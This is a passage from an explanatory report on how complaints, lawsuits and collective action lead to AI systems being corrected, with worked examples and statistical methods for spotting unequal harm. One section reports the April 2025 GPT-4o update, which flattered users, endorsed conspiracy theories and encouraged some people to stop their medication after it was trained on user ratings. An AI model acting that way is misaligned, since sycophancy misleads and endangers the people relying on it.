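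Meta can also change its policies without consulting the Oversight Board. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its US fact-checking programme. That April, the Board criticised the company for acting hastily and for not disclosing whether it had first assessed the effects on human rights. The Board could recommend that Meta assess those effects but could not suspend the changes in the meantime.

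### How 43 disputes over AI unfolded

Pi, who also wrote the redress study with Proctor, led *Push and Pushback*, which examines what happens when people make public demands of an organisation. Pi and colleagues searched a database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "petition", and added cases from earlier research and the press. From 87 candidates they kept 43 in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The team stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new patterns.

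Such a sample leaves out quiet fixes and unanswered letters, so it cannot give a success rate. The coding is also uneven in places. The study's table lists compensation in a wage dispute at McDonald's, but its summary of the case says proceedings are still going on. The study is better evidence of how organisations resist and what made some of them change.

People directly affected by the system took part in 26 of the 43 disputes, but they acted without a union, campaign group, regulator or other ally in only two. One was a customer's lawsuit over voice recordings at a McDonald's drive-through, which ended without a result. The other, the study's closest example of an ordinary complaint correcting a system, began when Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about a discounted fare. He took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which awarded him compensation,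 and the airline then updated the chatbot.

Having allies also affected how people contested decisions. Affected individuals mostly complained or sued after suffering a loss. Campaign groups coordinated cases, approached regulators and ran media campaigns. Unions and groups of employees often acted before any harm had occurred. In 2018, for example, more than 4,000 Google employees petitioned the company to leave a military drone project.

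Organisations resisted in six ways, several of which were also used at the mines. They denied responsibility, as Air Canada did when it argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". They denied or played down the harm, defended the algorithm as the best choice, or refused to reveal how it worked. They tried to restrict who could challenge them and where. They also made concessions that were small, slow or both.

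The last two tactics can turn an appeal procedure into a way to contain complaints. In 2016 Arkansas introduced software to allocate hours of home care to disabled and elderly people, and it sharply cut care for nearly half of them. When recipients sued, the state argued that they had to finish its administrative appeals before going to court, but the state's Supreme Court rejected that argument. The state also made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the algorithm. If the court had accepted the state's argument, each claimant might have won back some hours in a separate hearing, but the algorithm would have stayed in use.

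The rejected warehouse applicant's closest counterpart is Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday answered that it only supplied software and employers made the decisions. In 2024 a judge rejected this defence and allowed the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent to proceed. In 2025 the court let other applicants join the age discrimination claim in a nationwide collective action, which addresses the problem of scattered applicants. The case remained unresolved, however, and Pi and colleagues link that to harm spread across thousands of people and many employers.

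By a rough count from the study's table, the organisation repaired or dropped the system, or policy or practice changed more widely, in 30 of the 43 disputes. People received compensation or got back what they had lost in only seven disputes, all among those 30. Six disputes had produced nothing of substance, and the other seven were unresolved. As in the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied, corrections outnumbered individual remedies, the reverse of the pattern at the mines. The main reason is probably that public campaigners want a system stopped, whereas a complaints office asks what one person would accept.

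Even a correction may not last, or may take years to complete. San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, but a 2024 lawsuit alleged that police had evaded the ban through outsiders, and voters weakened the city's oversight of surveillance tools that year. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the formula it used to set disabled people's care budgets. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt over its delays and appointed an official to supervise it, and the replacement was still incomplete in 2026.

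### Complaints, lawsuits, press and collective action

The disputes that ended in a correction moved at very different speeds.

| System | Main pressure | Time until the system changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's vaccine allocation | Protest by hospital staff | Days |
| UK exam grades | Student protest and legal threats | Days |
| Eating disorder helpline chatbot | Public criticism by users and experts | Weeks |
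| Air Canada's chatbot | One customer's tribunal case | About a year |
| Robodebt | Lawsuits, after tribunal rulings | Over two and a half years from the first known ruling |
| Houston's teacher ratings | Lawsuit by a teachers' union | About three years |
| Arkansas home care | Lawsuits and public outcry | About three years |
| Idaho care budgets | Lawsuit | Unfinished after 14 years |

Protest and publicity, which look like the fastest routes, worked quickly where the harm was obvious, one institution was clearly to blame and a replacement was available. UK exam boards could return to teachers' grades within days, and the helpline could switch its chatbot off, but Idaho had to build a new way of setting budgets. Publicity also failed in several disputes where the demand threatened something the organisation valued more than its reputation, such as Google's cloud contract with the Israeli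 government, which the company could not leave.

Lawsuits are slow, but they can force an organisation to hand over evidence and change how it treats everyone affected. When Idaho called its formula a trade secret, the plaintiffs argued that people could not fairly contest a benefit cut without knowing the reason for it. Houston's teachers made a similar argument. The Idaho plaintiffs did not have to prove a fault in the software to argue this. An applicant who cannot inspect a screening tool might likewise do better to demand a fair procedure than to try to prove the tool is biased. Someone must still enforce a favourable ruling, as Idaho's history shows.

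Collective action is the only route here that has regularly changed the terms of AI use before harm occurred. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won contract terms on AI. But unlike rejected applicants, they had a union, and the studios needed their work.

Complaint channels did badly at getting faulty rules corrected, even allowing for a sample that favours public disputes. In the Robodebt and Meta cases, where the records are detailed enough to check, a faulty rule stayed in use despite hundreds of successful appeals. Complaint channels were much better at helping individuals. Appeals overturned nearly 400,000 Medicare denials in one year, and no lawsuit could have helped that many patients while they still needed treatment.

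Complaints can also supply the evidence for the slower routes. The reversal rate on appeal was central to the case against UnitedHealth, and the Oversight Board used the 215 Colombian appeals to argue for changing how Meta manages its image banks. In both disputes, someone outside the organisation obtained evidence of the pattern in the appeals and used it. Carney's rulings were at least as clear, but they stayed in private files. His tribunal was more independent than the Oversight Board, but the main difference between them was that Meta had to answer the Board's recommendations in public.

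## The steps from a complaint to a corrected AI system

A complaint about an AI system can get lost as easily as Carney's rulings on Robodebt did, because correcting the software requires different people, records and money than reversing one decision does. The table shows every step for the rejected warehouse applicant's complaint.

| Step | Who needs the power to act | How the path can stop |
|---|---|---|
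| Link the complaint to a logged decision and software version | Employer | Nobody kept the log |
| Reproduce the result | Software firm, or an employer with access to the old version | The firm has deleted that version |
| Locate the fault | An investigator with access to both companies | Each company blames the other |
| Remedy the individual | Complaints reviewer | She can only recommend a remedy |
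| Run a look-back review | A manager who can approve many remedies at once | Lawyers fear what it will find |
| Choose a repair | Whoever controls the faulty part | The employer treats the case as finished |
| Test for new errors | Testers who can block a release | No test covers the people affected |
| Deploy the repair | Software firm, for all its customers | Some customers keep the old version |
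| Tell complainants | Complaints office | The company corrects the fault quietly |
| Watch for recurrence | Staff who did not make the repair | They count only new complaints |

The mining offices mostly stopped at the individual remedy, and an ordinary appeal ends there too.

### Locating the fault

Staff must be able to trace the complaint to one decision. A reference number in the rejection letter is enough if they can use it to retrieve the application as the software read it, the version in use that day, the score of 63 and the cut-off of 70. They then run the same application through the same version. If it scores 66 this time, they can run it 20 more times to see whether the score varies between runs. If it stays at 66, someone may have changed the version without recording it, which could have affected everyone who applied after the change.

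Once she can reproduce the score, the investigator can look for the fault by changing one thing at a time:

- If the software misread a date on his CV, correcting the date will change the score.
- If a written rule deducts points for employment gaps, switching it off will raise his score to 75.
- If there is no such rule but the score falls when she adds a gap to an otherwise identical application, the model has learned the penalty from its training data.
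- If the score seems fair, the cut-off may be too high. People hired with a score of 71 may do the job as well as people who scored 90, in which case some of those just below 70 probably could too.
- If a recruiter was supposed to read every application scoring between 60 and 70 and nobody read his, the fault lies in how people used the software.

Outsiders can seldom do any of this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents contain only what someone has published or volunteered, and that outsiders cannot analyse causes when developers keep their reports internal. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would have had developers send the authorities a root cause analysis after a serious incident, but one rejected job application would probably not count as a serious incident.

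*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) is a rare public record of complaints leading to repairs. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, the vendor of Hyperscribe, which listens to medical appointments and drafts entries for the patient's chart. Clinicians left 107 comments in three months, eight of them about the software confusing who had said what. In one case, when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, the software recorded them as hers.

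The team traced this fault to vague instructions about identifying speakers. It rewrote the instructions to distinguish the patient, the clinician and the family, and switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling voices apart. After a release in November 2024, comments about this fault almost stopped. The clinicians could report it because they had heard the conversation and could read the draft. A job applicant sees neither the software's version of his CV nor his score, so his complaint will usually be much vaguer and harder to investigate.

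### Repairing and testing the system

The applicant should get his interview as soon as the reviewer upholds his complaint, since fixing the software could take weeks. The reviewer also has to record why she reversed the decision, or nobody will know what to search for in other cases. The look-back review should start from the day the penalty was added to the software, which may be long before anyone complained.

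The possible repairs differ in speed and side effects. An employer can delete a written rule in minutes. It can lower the cut-off just as quickly, but less precisely. If each of the 240 wrongly rejected applicants lost 12 points, they scored between 58 and 69, so a cut-off of 58 would reach them all but also let in everyone else in that range. Retraining on corrected data can remove a learned penalty, though the new model may penalise something that often goes with caring, such as part-time work. Rolling back to the previous version is fast, but it helps only if an update introduced the fault, and it brings back any older faults. Withdrawing the software stops the harm at once but leaves the employer with thousands of applications to read.

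Before deploying a repair, testers should run old applications through the new version and check who does worse as well as who does better. With a shortlist of fixed length, the repair may be bad if most of the 240 people who lose their places are disabled or over 55.

Hyperscribe's developers tested seven versions of it on 823 cases. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on the scoring criteria, and testing each version then cost about $3,600 in computing. A software firm can afford such testing more easily than a small employer can, and it can use the same tests for all its customers.

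Most of the measured improvement seems to have come from outside suppliers' newer AI models rather than from feedback. The median score stayed at 83% to 84% through the first four versions, which included new instructions and a new structure, then rose to about 95% when the team switched to the newer models. However, an overall score might not show the effect of a narrow repair, such as the one for confused speakers.

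Shah and colleagues also report that the share of comments about errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December. This share doesn't show how many appointments had errors, and it would also fall if frustrated clinicians stopped commenting. The team logged only six outcomes as an improvement made.

After deployment, the office should write to everyone who raised the problem, including people whose complaints it had rejected. Checking whether the problem has recurred is harder. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing incidents by a measure of how much people use the system, then correcting for late reports and for surges in media attention. Late reports matter a great deal just after a repair. If half of all complainants take more than a month to write, complaints about new decisions will appear to have fallen by at least half after a month, even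 if the repair did nothing. The employer can avoid this problem by testing the system every month with pairs of applications that are identical except for an employment gap, which works even if nobody complains.

### Complaint bias

The number of complaints depends on people's willingness to complain as well as on the system's errors. For any group of people,

**rate of justified complaints = wrongful-decision rate × chance that a wronged person complains**

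An invented system that makes 100,000 decisions shows how misleading the complaint rate can be.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful-decision rate | 2% | 6% | 2.4% |
| People wronged | 1,800 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Chance that a wronged person complains | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Justified complaints | 180 | 12 | 192 |
| Complaints per 1,000 decisions | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

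A manager who sees only the last two rows will conclude that the system works better for group B, although its error rate for that group is three times as high. If she upholds all 192 complaints and does nothing else, 2,208 of the 2,400 errors remain. If she also has the software repaired based on these complaints, she will probably start with the problems that affect group A.

Group B may complain less for many reasons. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how an incident reaches a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and report it, and the database must then pick up the report. Cases are lost at every stage, so if half survive each of the five, only about 3% reach the database. The cases most likely to drop out are slow, diffuse harms to people who are poor, live in remote areas or don't speak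 English. The framework's example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone identifying the pattern.

Even well-paid professionals can differ greatly in how willing they are to complain. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments on note-taking software in a large US hospital system. The software handled 50,123 appointments for 470 physicians. Only 55 of the physicians left any written comments, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467 comments. One category of complaints, about sleep medicine, appears to come from a single busy specialist. The other 415 physicians may have had no problems, or may have corrected the errors themselves without telling anyone.

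A random audit avoids the bias. If reviewers checked 500 decisions from each group in the invented example, they would expect to find about 10 errors in group A and 30 in group B. Audits cost more than waiting for complaints, and reviewers can find only the errors they know how to recognise. Complaints are better at revealing kinds of harm nobody had thought to look for.

### Testing reports for groups that suffer more harm

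Complaints can still reveal unequal treatment if someone analyses them together. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for finding groups that are overrepresented among complainants. It divides each group's share of complainants by its share of everyone the system affects. If women over 55 make up 5% of applicants and 12% of complainants, the ratio is 2.4. The test flags a group when there is strong evidence that this ratio exceeds a limit chosen in advance.

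The test is repeated after every report, so it must allow for the suspicious runs that will eventually appear by chance. One version works like a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants and the limit is 1.5 times that share, so the group should account for no more than 15% of reports. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the group's share is above 15%. At a medium stake, each report from the group multiplies her money by 1.425, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.925. If the group's true share is exactly 15%, the average multiplier is 1 and she can't expect to gain. If the share is higher, a well-chosen stake makes her money grow, and the algorithm adjusts the stake as reports arrive.

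With 29 groups and a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm about any of them, the alarm goes off when her money reaches $290, which is 29 divided by 0.1.

An excess of reports does not prove an excess of harm, because some groups complain more readily. The two are related as follows:

**overrepresentation among reports = relative risk of harm × relative readiness to report**

Readiness to report is a group's number of reports per actual harm, relative to the average for everyone. If no group's readiness exceeds 1.25, a group overrepresented among reports by a factor of at least 1.75 must suffer at least 1.4 times the average rate of harm. The analyst has to assume the figure of 1.25 because she cannot determine it from the reports alone. She must also know each group's share of the population and define the groups beforehand. The basic version assumes that reports are independent draws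 from a stable pattern, which would not hold during a coordinated campaign.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on two sets of US data. The results below are for the betting version.

| | Vaccine side effects | Mortgage refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccine | Refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income |
| Reports | Real, in the order they arrived | Simulated from 2019 lending data |
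| Groups | 29, by age and sex | 115, by race, age and sex |
| Limit | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Reports before the first alarm | 61 | 403 to 638 on average |
| Group flagged first | Men aged 18 to 29 | Varied, with an average risk 1.65 to 1.70 times the norm |

The vaccine alarm would have sounded on 23 March 2021, before studies confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group. But the test covered only heart inflammation, a side effect that had to be specified in advance and that doctors had already begun to suspect from individual cases.

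The mortgage results are weaker evidence because Dai and colleagues simulated the complaints. They used three patterns of complaining, including one in which applicants with the worst finances complained most. Under that pattern, a faster but less rigorous version of the test, with the limit at 1.6, first flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 1.05 times the norm. The betting version performed better, but with the limit at 1.8 it needed between 4,629 and 16,425 reports on average, and few complaints offices receive that many about one system. The method also takes longer to detect harm to a small group than equally disproportionate harm to a large one.

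The test would miss group B in the invented example. The group's risk is 2.5 times the average, but its wronged members are only a quarter as likely to complain. Multiplying the two gives 0.625, so group B is underrepresented among the complaints and no sensible limit would flag it. The assumption about readiness to report guards against false alarms from groups that complain a lot, but it doesn't help detect harm to a group that rarely complains. If group B's wronged members complained as often as group A's, they would file 60 of 240 complaints, or 2.5 times their share of decisions, and the test could find them. Making it easier to complain therefore improves the statistics as well as helping individuals.

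### Who looks for the pattern

Somebody also has to be responsible for running such tests. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025, revised 2026), Dai, Raji and colleagues compare two American reporting systems. Health agencies monitor the vaccine reports for side effects that appear unusually often. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) mainly passes each complaint to the bank or lender, which has to answer it. Academics have found troubling trends in the CFPB's data, but Dai, Raji and colleagues did not know of any enforcement or legislation prompted by insights from the database.

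The choice of organisation also affects what happens next. A developer can correct the system but may ignore the results or keep them secret. A deployer, such as the hospital or the employer, can change how its staff use the product and push the developer to fix it. An outside group has less information, but it can go to the press or to court if its money lasts. Mozilla, a non-profit, collected evidence from volunteers that YouTube's algorithm was recommending videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm as a result.

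Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Most of the work described here comes from one group of researchers in Berkeley, who ran their statistical tests on old data. It is still unclear whether a company would act on a live alarm.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In one well-documented case, a correction followed complaints in less than a week. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. It praised almost any idea, supported conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication.

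User feedback was partly to blame for the update's flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

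The same preference hid the problem before release. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and released the update. Satisfaction had already proved a poor measure at Cerrejón, and it was a worse one here because a person might well click thumbs-up after the model confirmed their delusion.

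| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Meanwhile, users were posting examples on social media. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed widespread public complaints. OpenAI's account lists user feedback among the signals it was watching but does not say how much the public posts contributed. They probably mattered, since the ratings and trials had favored the update.

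Dai and colleagues suggest that Twitter served as a reporting system, because likes and reposts showed that many people had the same problem. The fault was also unusually easy to publicise, since anyone could reproduce it in a minute and the results were often funny. A penalty for employment gaps is harder to publicise because it isn't funny and people can't reproduce it so easily.

Several steps that would be difficult for the employer were easy for OpenAI because it controlled the whole system, knew which update had caused the fault, and still had the old version. Afterwards it promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the ratings look good. Its account does not describe any search for users who had received dangerous advice, so the path did not include the individual remedy or the look-back review.

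The rollback also did not address a slower problem. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a large Reddit forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship had begun to rise soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the faulty update. The researchers used software to identify topics in the posts and a sequential test to check whether any topic was growing. If run at the time, the test could have flagged the rise by October 2024. Unlike the earlier test for unequal harm, this method does not need a list of groups or harms in advance. But people who post on Reddit are a poor sample of ChatGPT's users, and more posts about therapy do not necessarily mean more harm, since many described real help.

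When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the forum's complaints about the new model involved emotional attachment or support. Many users wanted the old model back. A company that acted on the number of complaints alone would have restored a model that worried researchers because people had become attached to it.

### Mass-produced complaints

AI has also made complaints much easier to write. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which requests to a public service had grown more numerous or complex. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and other reputable sources blamed it in the rest. In most cases, people used a chatbot to write the text and submitted it themselves. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to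 German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

Schmitz and colleagues included only cases that someone had already attributed to AI, so they make no claim about how much of the increase AI caused. Other reports from 2026 also link rising complaints to AI without establishing how much of the rise it caused. Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that Ireland's data protection regulator asked people to keep complaints short after a surge in AI-written ones. Lewis (2026) reports in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* that a Welsh council noticed more social services complaints that were probably AI-written. Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than two years earlier, but Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, lists housing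 reform and greater awareness of rights as causes alongside AI.

Making it easier to complain could reduce complaint bias. If chatbots raised the share of group B's wronged members who complain from 2% to 10%, the group's complaints would rise from 12 to 60. But if mainly group A used the chatbots, the gap between the groups would widen.

They also make fraud easier. Food Safety News' *AI being used to file fake food complaints, says Food Alert* (2026) describes people claiming refunds with manipulated pictures of mould and undercooked meat. An employer that logs its software's decisions is better protected against fraud than a restaurant, because it can check whether the decision took place and rerun it. If 300 nearly identical letters about employment gaps match 300 real rejections, and rerunning each application without the gap changes the result, the complaints are justified even if they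 came from one campaign.

Public bodies have often chosen the cruder defence of making requests harder to submit, which Schmitz and colleagues found in 14 of the 84 cases. Such measures are quick and usually work, but fees and compulsory in-person visits deter poor and vulnerable people most. If a fee put off three quarters of group B's complainants, its 12 complaints would fall to three, and the worst-treated group would look even safer. Schmitz and colleagues prefer digital identity checks, which let an agency limit the number of requests from each person but would do little about a single 4,000-page letter.

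The CFPB has made it harder for outsiders to see patterns in consumer complaints. The number of complaints it received rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, according to Berry (2026) in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*. The bureau blamed credit-repair firms and social media influencers, who can produce complaints in bulk without AI. In August 2026 it announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts, which it considered one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the bureau was also dropping its charts, and that consumer advocates expected misconduct to become harder to spot.

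Complaints are one-sided, which is a reason to analyse them carefully, but outsiders can no longer do this with the accounts the bureau withholds. It is also unclear how well the bureau analyses them. In December the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that the CFPB had not answered its questions about how it maintains and analyses data in the changed system. *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the bureau's general counsel called this a "non-existent issue".

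### Automated complaint handling

In 21 of the 84 cases, agencies also responded to the surge by introducing AI tools of their own, mostly for a single task such as summarising public comments or detecting fake medical certificates. An employer could use software to find the logged decision, rerun it and group similar complaints, all of which would help its staff notice a shared fault.

Sorting complaints with software risks overlooking real concerns. When Dai and colleagues used software to group the 467 comments from physicians, the first attempt put 148 in a noise category, although they clearly contained safety concerns. The groups became clearer after the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety and ran the software again. Language models then summarised the groups reasonably well. A busy complaints office might have stopped after the first attempt and never read almost a third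 of its complaints.

Software that filters complaints adds another factor to the complaint formula, the chance that a justified complaint reaches a person. Suppose the software passes on 95% of group A's complaints but only half of group B's, perhaps because group B's wording is unusual. Staff would then see 171 complaints from group A and six from group B.

When software rejects a complaint, it makes another automated decision about the same person, possibly with the same fault as the original. The office should therefore let only people reject complaints. Staff should also read a random sample of the complaints the software sets aside, and have the authority to reopen the whole batch if they find justified complaints in the sample.
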